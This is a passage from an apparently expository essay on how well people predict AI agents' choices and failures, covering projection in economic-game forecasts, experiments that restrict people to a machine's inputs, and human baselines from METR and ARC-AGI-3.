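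Relative accuracy is 1 if the average prediction equals the model's choice and 0 if it equals the average choice people made for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average prediction was 6.2 points from people's own average choice and 41.1 points from the model's, so relative accuracy was 6.2 ÷ 47.3, or 0.13. Results were similar for the other questions.

| Question | People's own average | Average prediction for the model | Model's average | Relative accuracy |
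|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, % | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

Relative accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine questions. On eight of them, the average prediction moved from people's own average toward the model's, but only by a small part of the distance. On the bet with a 35% chance of winning, it moved away from the model's. People bet 32 tokens and predicted 36 for the model, which bet 12. Relative accuracy uses only distances, so it doesn't show the direction of the movement, and it also doesn't show how large the errors were. When the stranger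 received only half of each token given, relative accuracy was 0.17, but people missed the model's choice by only 9 tokens.

The last row of the table covers a game in which each player guesses a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone worked that out, the best guess would be 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a version of this game against language models. Among those who chose zero, six said they expected the models to reason their way to it, and four expected the models to choose it as a way of cooperating. They attributed far more reasoning to the models than He and colleagues' participants did, but zero would also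 have been a poor forecast for GPT-4o, which answered 24 on average.

### Projection onto the model

Predictions varied widely between participants, and He and colleagues found that people's predictions depended on what they would do themselves. For each question, the researchers calculated a projection coefficient, which is how much a person's prediction rose when her own choice was one unit higher. It ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 when the stranger received double.

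When the task was to give away part of 100 tokens, the coefficient was 0.35. Someone who kept everything would typically predict that the model gives away 22 tokens, while someone who gave away half would predict 40. The model gave away 49, so the second prediction was closer, but only because the model also gave away about half.

He and colleagues added a tenth question, about giving away part of 200 tokens, which participants had not answered for themselves. People who had been generous in the other questions predicted a more generous model here too, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Some participants may have answered carelessly, which would make the coefficients too low, and correcting for this raised most of them by about 0.05 to 0.12.

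Projection can be rational. If you know only that a chatbot learned from human writing, your own choice is some evidence of what it might do. But it is only one person's choice, and participants presumably knew that other people would choose differently. All 300 predicted the same number for each question, so a generous participant and a selfish one who both projected their own choices couldn't both be right.

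Projection works much better when the target is another person. In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who predicted the average choice of other participants instead of the model's. They projected their own choices to a similar degree (the coefficients for the model were on average 0.87 times those for people), but their predictions were far more accurate. They expected 56% of people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did. They expected people to give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the average was 20. The two groups of participants differed somewhat in age and sex, but that is unlikely to explain why predictions in the prisoner's dilemma were off by 1 percentage point for people and 41 for the model.

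People seem to have predicted the model much as they predict each other, and the method failed because the model chose differently from people. The log-loss calculation implies this failure for a forecaster who has the right information but the wrong idea of the agent's policy.

People who used AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than others, and neither were paying subscribers. People who spent longer than average on a prediction projected slightly less. The 11% of participants who copied text from the page at least once made errors about 15% smaller, possibly because some of them pasted the question into a chatbot.

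Participants did not know which model they were predicting. The researchers gave the same prompts to three other models, and the answers varied greatly.

| Model | Chance of cooperating, % | Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93 | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50 | 0 |

For someone who doesn't know which of these four models is answering, the best forecast of cooperation is their average, 38%. The participants' 51% looks more reasonable against that average than against GPT-4o's rate alone. Given the same prompt, one model nearly always cooperated and another never did, so the prompt reveals little about a model's policy.

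The participants' position differed from the model's in other ways too. They saw the prisoner's dilemma as a table of payoffs, while the model received it in sentences. The model had to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning, while the participants could take their time. When they made their own choices, they were spending their own money, hadn't yet seen the model's instructions, and weren't asked to choose as an assistant acting for a busy stranger. Someone who splits her own money evenly with another participant might hesitate to give away half of a client's money, so her choice wasn't a response to the model's situation.

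GPT-4o is now an old model, and He and colleagues expect that newer models' choices may be closer to what people imagine. They think projection will last longer, because people with different preferences will probably keep making different predictions about the same answer.

A more human-like AI could even leave its users worse off. He and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of a user who decides whether to delegate a choice to an AI. Her loss is the square of the distance between the AI's choice and the one she would want. Suppose she can take a default option with an expected loss of 1, and the effort of studying the decision herself would count as a larger loss. The AI's choice is 2.1 units from hers, for a loss of 4.4, but she perceives only half the distance and expects a loss of 1.1, so she keeps the default. If the developer improves the AI so that its choice is 1.9 units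 away, she expects a loss of 0.9 and delegates, and her actual loss rises from 1 to 3.6.

### Direct tests

None of these researchers randomly assigned some people to receive the machine's information and others not to. Kandul and colleagues randomized only whether participants knew who was flying. *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), the plan He and colleagues preregistered, puts all participants in a single condition. So nobody knows whether those participants would have predicted GPT-4o less accurately without seeing its instructions, or without first answering the questions themselves.

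The classifier experiments come closer to measuring how much seeing the machine's input helps, because chance performance can stand in for a group without that input. Someone who couldn't see the pattern and had to choose between the machine's label and a random one would be right half the time, so seeing the pattern raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. But this compares having the machine's input with having no information. An overseer usually has some of an agent's information already, plus some facts the agent lacks, and wants to know how much better she could predict the agent if she were in exactly its position.

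A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that tests this with language-model agents. The nearest direct test used a robot. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) addresses the common mistake of assuming that a robot can see as widely as a person. People can see across more than 180 degrees, but Pepper, the humanoid robot in the study, sees only about 54. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, someone asked a robot tidying the middle of a table to pass a cup from the far end. The cup was outside the robot's view, but participants assumed the robot could see it and expected the robot to hand it over.

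In the new experiment, 41 people wearing augmented-reality headsets judged which tools and parts on a table the robot could see, sometimes unaided and sometimes with one of four markers of its field of view. All four markers made these judgments more accurate. Virtual blocks on the table showing where the robot's view ended gave the highest accuracy but took people longer to use. Deepening the robot's eye sockets to match its camera's angle also helped.

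Showing people the limits of a machine's observations can correct their beliefs about what it observes. Some of the advantage of the blocks on the table may come from practice, because participants always saw them after three other conditions. The larger limitation for an overseer is that participants were asked what the robot could see, not what it would do. In the billing case, an overseer who saw a marker where Claude Code had cut the log would know that the agent never saw the warning about the settings file, but she would still have to work out that it would edit tax.py.

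*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) tests predictions of actions. People first watched three complete runs of a simple scripted agent moving around a grid. They then saw the first part of a new run, with 19 of the agent's actions and everything it had observed up to that point, and predicted its next five steps. This is the kind of forecast described earlier, in which the record stops just before an action. The experiments vary whether a person or a script is being predicted, but they don't vary how much the forecaster knows. A fixed-rule script is also much simpler than a language model.

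Studies of people using language-model agents suggest that a mismatch in information causes trouble. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants tried commercial agents, including OpenAI's Operator. Some thought they had to give the agent a task one step at a time, so their first prompt contained only the first step. The agent treated that step as the entire task. It lacked the users' information about the remaining steps, much as the agent in the billing example lacked the overseer's information about the settings file. But the study measured how usable the agents were and didn't ask people to predict them.

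Some newer tools let people see part of the information available to an agent while it works. *MemoSync* (2026) describes two interfaces that show a coding agent's memory in a sidebar and differ only in how a developer can change it. Because both show the memory, comparing them can't measure how much seeing it helps people predict the agent. That would require one group with the sidebar and one without, both predicting what the agent does next.

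## Experiments that restrict people to a machine's inputs

The people who predicted AlexNet or GPT-4o could still draw on everything they knew. Other researchers have tried to limit what people can draw on by disguising familiar objects, cutting the time to think, or replacing sight and hearing with sensor readings. Most of them recorded what people did under the restriction without trying to forecast a machine, but an overseer can compare those actions with the machine's. If the two match, she could do an agent's task under the agent's limits and use her own actions as the forecast.

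### A video game without familiar objects

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, redrew a game so that players could no longer use their knowledge of the world. In the original, a character climbs ladders, fetches a key and opens a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys but didn't explain the goal, which anyone who sees a key and a door can guess. The rules and the shortest route stayed the same in every version below, and 120 people recruited online played each one.

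| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as the monster as coins and the spikes as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
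| All cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random. Many quit, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep the rest playing.

The researchers also trained a reinforcement-learning agent with no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. Disguising the objects, adding decoys or texturing the empty space did not significantly affect its performance. But making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of steps it needed, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patches of an image alike.

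Hiding the cues made people explore more like a beginner agent, but they still learned much faster. In a simpler game, people made about 3,000 key inputs in just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million to finish. At the same rate, people with every object cue hidden made roughly 60,000 inputs in the 20 minutes they took to finish a harder game, a small fraction of what the agent needed for the easier one. These people still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

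Knowledge can also cause failures that a machine avoids. In another small game, 30 people missed hidden rewards because they went straight to a princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

This restriction makes a person's position less like that of a language-model agent. The model has learned from human writing that keys open doors, so a person who can't recognize a key has less information than the model does.

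### Pictures too brief for a second look

In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people had time to study each adversarial image. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons to say, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog. Such a brief glimpse leaves the brain little time to send signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones, a kind of feedback that the networks in the study lacked.

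The researchers also adjusted the networks by adding a layer that blurred each picture toward its edges, as the eye does, so that the networks couldn't rely on detail that a viewer wouldn't see. They then altered photographs so that ten networks at once would mistake a cat for a dog, or a dog for a cat.

People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. Any added noise could have that effect, so the researchers also tried turning the noise upside down before adding it. People made fewer mistakes with the upside-down noise, although the difference was only borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes. In another test, neither answer was correct. People might see an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the networks' answer more than half the time, as they did with the other kinds of pictures.

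Under time pressure, people's errors shifted toward the networks' errors, but the effect was much weaker in people. The alterations fooled two networks that weren't used to design them between 57% and 89% of the time. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the targeted noise than with the upside-down noise. With no time limit, people generally weren't fooled. Someone who studies an agent's screenshot at leisure may fail to predict an error that she would have made herself at a glance.

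### Operators with a robot's senses

Robot designers often run Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act on its own. *Ghost-in-the-Machine reveals human social signals for human–robot interaction* (Loth, Jettka and colleagues, 2015) reports that the operators in more than 80% of such studies had direct video and sound. They could respond to a sigh or a joke that the robot's software would never detect, so the designers couldn't build a robot that did the same.

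Sequeira, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Social Interaction Strategies for Robots from Restricted-Perception Wizard-of-Oz Studies*, removed this advantage. Their robot tutored pairs of teenagers playing a game about building a sustainable city. The operator, an expert they had trained for the task, received only what the robot's software could extract, such as facial expressions, where the students were looking, who was speaking, a few keywords and the state of the game. The operator could respond only with gestures and remarks from the robot's own list.

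The designers then tried to learn the operator's policy from the logs of sessions with 56 students. The operator had done nothing in about 90% of the recorded cases, so a program that always did nothing would match the logs very well but be useless as a tutor. The operator also responded differently to identical readings, and in the same way to very different ones. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy readings and partly to knowledge the sensors didn't supply, such as what the game was meant to teach and that some students might be playing for the first time.

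The designers were using models to predict a person, which is the reverse of an overseer's task. They had the operator's inputs and a record of every choice, but their models still predicted those choices poorly. They therefore wrote many of the robot's rules by hand and used the learned part only in situations where the operator had been fairly consistent.

Students then rated the robot on five-point scales. Its liveliness score was 3.78 when the restricted operator controlled it, 3.76 when an operator could see and hear everything, and 3.35 when it ran on its own. Likeability ratings followed a similar pattern. These ratings measure students' impressions rather than the robot's choices, but they suggest that losing the video and sound mattered less than replacing the person with software.

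Loth and colleagues made a more direct comparison using data from a robot bartender. They showed 29 people its sensor readings as arrows and traffic lights, without video or sound, and asked them to choose its actions. People decided when to acknowledge a customer mainly by whether the customer was close to the bar and facing it. The face-direction sensor had failed and never registered anyone looking at the bar. People ignored it and used the direction of the customer's body instead.

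The participants also needed less data than the robot had used to serve the same customers, although they had no time limit and took about 18 seconds to decide on a greeting. Restricting them to the robot's inputs didn't make them fail as it did, so someone in their position who predicted the robot's actions from her own would have overestimated how well it tended bar.

### Guessing the next token

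Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people try this on passages from the web. Participants guessed a token, saw the right one, then guessed the next. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Even a model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3 beat every participant.

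Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the gap. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%. The way text is split into tokens may explain part of it, since a player who expects the right word can still misjudge where the token ends. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But this also removed many rare names, which models may predict better than people do.

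People write more coherent text than the small models that beat them at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a model learns to assign a probability to every plausible one. But an overseer doesn't have to predict an agent's exact tokens, since the billing agent could introduce its repair in many ways and still edit tax.py.

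### A word as two numbers

Even these players didn't receive what a model receives, because they read letters on a screen. A model gets only each token's number in a fixed list, which for GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries. If "straw" were number 41,207 and "berry" were number 8,313 (both numbers are invented), a model asked to count the Rs in "strawberry" would receive the word as those two numbers. Nothing about the number 8,313 indicates that "berry" contains two Rs.

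A person who gets only the two numbers can't tell whether they refer to a fruit or a tax form. But the model has learned from an enormous amount of text what tends to appear around each number. For example, 8,313 often follows the number for "blue", and 41,207 has to do with hats and drinks on its own but with jam when 8,313 comes next. A person couldn't read enough numbers in a lifetime to learn all this from them.

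If she gets the list as well, she can read "strawberry" immediately, but she also sees its letters, which the model didn't receive. With only the numbers, she knows less than the model, so neither condition puts her in the model's position.

The closest human equivalent may be a child who can talk but can't read. The child knows what a strawberry is, but not how many Rs the word has unless someone has said so. A model can likewise learn spellings from texts that spell words out, so it may well answer correctly. An overseer can't forget how to read, but if she knows about tokens, she can predict that questions about letters are riskier than they look. She bases that prediction on a theory of the machine, just as Dennett said anyone would need a theory of a bridge to predict what it will do.

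### Puzzles and web pages as text

Other inputs lose their layout when they become text. In the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are stored as lists of whole numbers, which software can display as colored squares, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. *H-ARC* (2024), a large study of human performance, used the visual version.

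There seems to be no controlled study of people solving ARC puzzles as text. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post by someone who builds AI models, suggests that most people couldn't do it because the patterns are hard to find among the numbers.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models, unlike people, did worse when they received the grids as images, partly because they confused neighboring squares. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing the same grid as text, including with commas and with spaces, and found that a poor choice could lower a model's performance by around 10%.

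An overseer who tried the puzzles as text would probably fail many of them because she couldn't see the picture, though she may understand the rules once she sees the colors. Her failures would therefore be weak evidence of which puzzles a model would fail. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone argues that a failure may reflect the conditions of a test rather than a missing ability, and that fair comparisons have to allow for this. The overseer's results on the colored version may also be a poor guide, because grid size can affect a model differently from a person. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas found that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, beat the average person on small grids but did worse than people on the largest. For people, according to H-ARC, much of the difficulty comes from something other than size.

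Web agents can also get different information from a page than a person would. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that never sees the page itself. At each step it gets its instructions, its last action, any error message, the page's address and a list of the visible items it can click, each with a code such as "a51". If the conversation grows past 26,000 tokens, a short summary replaces the oldest steps. Other agents get more than a person would. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that the text version of a page can include content that is hidden or off-screen for human visitors.

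### Screen-reader users and a keyboard-only agent

Blind people who use screen readers come close to receiving a page as text, because the software reads it aloud one item at a time. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) compared eight blind and low-vision people with an agent on 60 everyday computer tasks. The participants had used screen readers for 14 years on average, so they weren't beginners like Silverman's blindfolded students. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models are now more capable.

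The study restricted the machine instead of the people. In one condition, the agent could use only the keyboard, as screen-reader users do. It still received images of the screen, so it shared those users' controls but not their observations. Its success rate fell from 78% to 42%, while the blind and low-vision participants had a success rate of about 85%.

| Type of task | Blind and low-vision participants, % completed | Keyboard-only agent, % completed |
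|---|---|---|
| System settings and files | 94 | 75 |
| Web browsing | 93 | 50 |
| Editing documents | 88 | 58 |
| Audio and video | 83 | 8 |
| Work across several programs | 66 | 17 |

The two columns rank the types of task in nearly the same order, so the participants' results are a fair guide to which types are harder for the agent. But estimates of the agent's chance of success on audio and video tasks would be far off if they were based on those results. There are also only 12 tasks of each type.

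The agent and the participants also failed in different ways. All eight participants failed a task that required recording part of the screen, because they didn't know the complicated keyboard shortcuts. The agent often completed every step except the last, such as pressing "Save", and then stopped. Participants listened for a confirmation before moving on, and when something went wrong they usually corrected that step, whereas the agent often started again. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a three-week study of blind people using an agent on their own tasks, also found that agents had trouble stopping at the right point.

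A third condition magnified the screen by 150%. Another model, Qwen3-VL, kept clicking where its target would have been on the unmagnified screen and failed every task. A person using a magnifier would notice after a click or two that her clicks were missing the target.

### The same mistakes, or only more of them

A restriction can lower a person's success rate to match an agent's without making her fail the same tasks. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue that researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether two decision makers use the same strategy, and should compare their errors trial by trial.

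In the token-guessing game, people were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%. If their errors were unrelated, a player and the model would both be right on 16% of tokens and both wrong on 31%, so their results would match on 47%. If the model also got every token that the player got, their results would match on 73%. A match rate near 47% would mean that a player's mistakes don't help predict which tokens the model will miss. Shlegeris and colleagues report only the accuracies, so the actual match rate is unknown.

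Only the experiment with briefly shown pictures separates shared errors from extra ones, and it found both. The researchers could also match nearly everything that mattered, including the blur of the eye. Researchers can give a person a robot's readings, an agent's controls or a time limit, but they can't remove what she already knows or give her what a model has learned. The bartender study suggests that a person's knowledge can make up for poor inputs, and the token game suggests that a model's knowledge can put it far ahead of a person.

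The outside engineer's failures under an agent's limits are therefore not yet good evidence that the agent will fail. The billing company could test this by giving her 50 old tickets that the agent has already attempted, with long output cut in the same way, and counting how many both fail. If she fails 20 and the agent fails 15, they would both fail about six by chance. An overlap of 12 would make her attempts worth paying for.

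## Human baselines on the tasks given to agents

AI companies and research groups already pay people to attempt agents' tasks, and they call the measured results a human baseline. They mostly use it to compare an AI system's ability with people's. An overseer could also use it to rank tasks by difficulty, assuming that the tasks that take people longest are also the hardest for the agent, or to forecast that the agent will fail a particular task. A baseline that is fair enough for comparing ability can still be a poor way to forecast a single failure.

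### Choosing the people and the conditions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends that people do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format, external tools and any worked examples the system gets. It also recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that the system outperforms.

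This sample suits a comparison between AI and people in general. It would be of little use to the billing company, which needs a sample of engineers. Most adults can't repair a billing program, so their failures wouldn't distinguish easy tickets from hard ones.

Giving people the same tools as the agent also takes some judgment. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users will have the whole system. But they note that tests of people usually restrict outside tools. If the agent has a code interpreter, researchers have to decide whether to give people one too, and whether to recruit only people who can program.

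Researchers can't make every test condition the same for humans and AI, so readers need to know what differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard, developed with 23 experts, for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how it recruited them and got them to perform well, what they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison. Citing Wei et al. (2025), McCaslin and colleagues warn that some developers claim their models score above the human average without defining how expert those humans were.

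STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could give people half the time it gave the model and still meet the standard by disclosing this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

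The best evidence that baselines can rank tasks comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, took people a few seconds, and the longest took many hours.

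METR collected more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, from professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. On the longer tasks, contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. For most of these tasks, METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, and did not allow AI help. On seven machine-learning research tasks, people had a fixed eight hours and could use AI tools.

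The longer a task took people, the less often models completed it. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate (the paper's chart gives an R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit). For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve:

chance of success = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the typical time taken by people who completed the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The slope *β* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer, and the function *σ* converts the result into a probability. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' horizons for 80% success were typically about a fifth as long as their horizons for 50%. On that basis, an overseer would give o3 an 80% chance on a task that takes people 22 minutes, 50% on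 one that takes 110 minutes, and 20% on one that takes about nine hours.

An overseer can make this forecast from a measured human time alone. But much of the fit comes from the wide range of task lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed all the tasks that take people less than a minute, 58% of a varied set lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and 4% of the eight-hour research tasks. An overseer could predict without a baseline that a model will be better at choosing a file than at a day of research. Overseers more often have to choose among tickets that would each take an engineer about an hour, and Kwa and colleagues caution that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for models.

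Suppose o3 always completes five of ten tasks that take people 110 minutes, and never completes the other five. The curve gives each task a 50% chance. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but no better than saying 50% without looking at the tasks.

To find what makes tasks hard for models beyond human completion time, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as surroundings that change on their own and irreversible mistakes. With each extra feature, the models' average success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what human completion time predicted. The ratings explained only about a quarter of the variation that completion time left unexplained, and they may explain less for future models, because the researchers picked features they expected to trouble current ones.

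The time people take on a task also includes work that an agent hardly has to do. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time refreshing their memory of things like how to forward a network port. A model reads a page of instructions in moments and may already know the command.

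### Contractors and people who know the code

METR deliberately designs its tasks to require little background knowledge of a project. To test how much this knowledge matters, the team took five real issues from one of its own code repositories. Outside contractors worked on four of them, and the team compared their times with how long the repository's maintainers had taken. The team split one issue in two, and the contractor attempted only one part. Three AI models, all now old, attempted the issues repeatedly. Maintainers scored the solutions from 0 to 1, where 0.75 meant that the code was good enough to use despite small flaws.

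| Issue | Maintainer, minutes | Contractor, minutes | GPT-4o, average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average score | o1, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 | 81 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| One part of a two-part issue | 5 | 69 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 | 93 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 | 113 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

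The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would suggest, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If the billing overseer could make the repair in five minutes and the outside engineer needed an hour and a half, the engineer's time would better predict the agent's performance.

A company couldn't predict which tickets an agent will fail from how long a person takes on them. Maintainers took equally long on the missing-file error and the comments ticket, and contractors took 81 minutes on the first and 93 on the second. The o1 model usually fixed the missing-file error but never completed the comments ticket, and the other two models did almost as badly on that ticket.

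The contractors and the models also had trouble for different reasons. Contractors often had to look up unfamiliar tools and techniques that the project used. The models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. An overseer who watched a contractor get stuck might therefore give the agent a guide to the tools, which it doesn't need. The comparison covers only four issues, with one contractor's time for each, which is too little to establish any of this firmly. Newer models may also handle a large codebase much better.

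Timing outsiders on a task is more reliable than estimating how long they would need. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming issues from public projects, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors attempted four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Some of the difference arises because the contractors hadn't spent those hours with the code, but an agent starting a new session often hasn't either.

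### The failures that a baseline discards

People made 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks and succeeded in 286. Kwa and colleagues calculated human times for most tasks from successful attempts only, reasoning that many of the failures had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. The pay also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit early so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Although METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task, people's success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low.

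Excluding these failures is defensible when the aim is to measure how long a task takes a capable person. The researchers acknowledge that it also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because only the faster or luckier people finish. But an overseer who wants to know whether people and agents fail the same tasks needs the discarded attempts. She would have to sort them by cause, keeping attempts that failed because of a mistake, such as misreading an error message, and dropping those that people abandoned for a better-paid task.

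Kwa and colleagues also examined how agents fail. In 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, the most common problem was repeating an action that had already failed (12 runs). Of 32 failed runs by o1, only two had that problem, but 16 ended because the agent abandoned the task or submitted an answer without checking it. Contractors also gave up early, but o1 couldn't have left for other work, so the similar outcome doesn't show that a person's reasons for quitting would help predict when the agent will quit.

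Some failures occurred even though the agent had what it needed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local guide to a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the interface's addresses first and opened the guide only after an error. In another, agents had to open a file whose text encoding they didn't know. They tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it. An engineer who knew that command would have run it at once and found the task easy. Having the same command line as the agent would have misled her about how it would do, because she would have thought to run the command and the agent didn't.

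### Games that people could solve

Anthropic's advice to engineers assumes that what is hard for a person is hard for an agent. The ARC Prize Foundation looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games on a grid of colored cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the goal or the controls, so the player has to discover them by experimenting.

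When the foundation released the games in March 2026, it reported that people could solve all of them. The best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

These figures measure different things. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level, so a game could count as solvable even if the other eight failed. A model's score depends on how many actions it uses. Its score on each level is the squared ratio of the actions a typical successful person needed to the actions the model used, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. A model that finished only the first of five levels, with twice as many actions as a person, would score 1.7% for that game.

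OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of people's play on the public games that the average tester would have scored 48% on the same measure. The average tester would probably have scored lower on the official test, because its games are harder. People were still far ahead of the models in March, but the gap was smaller than "100% against 0.5%" implies.

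The conditions differed too.

| | People in the foundation's tests | Models in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing specific to the game | They are playing a game and their goal is to win |
| View of the game | Pictures | Each grid written out as text |
| Limit | A prompt to stop after 20 minutes, and a cutoff at 30 | About five times the typical person's number of actions on each level |
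| Memory | Everything they remembered seeing and thinking | Past moves and brief notes, with the oldest removed when the record grew too long |
| Tools | No code interpreter or scratch pad | None supplied |
| Pay | $115 to $140 a session, plus $5 for each game solved | None |

The limits on people's time and models' moves seem to have mattered less than the difference in memory. OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see what it had done and a few notes, but not the plans or insights behind its moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

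OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of a later model found an even larger gap between setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's methods for preserving reasoning and summarizing long histories. In the second setup, the model scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's results.

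The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup by arguing that every developer's model should face the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups. Using one setup for all models makes sense for comparing them with each other, but the standard setup is less suitable for comparing them with people, because human testers, unlike the models, could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Comparing scores from different setups is worse still. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage put GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different setups.

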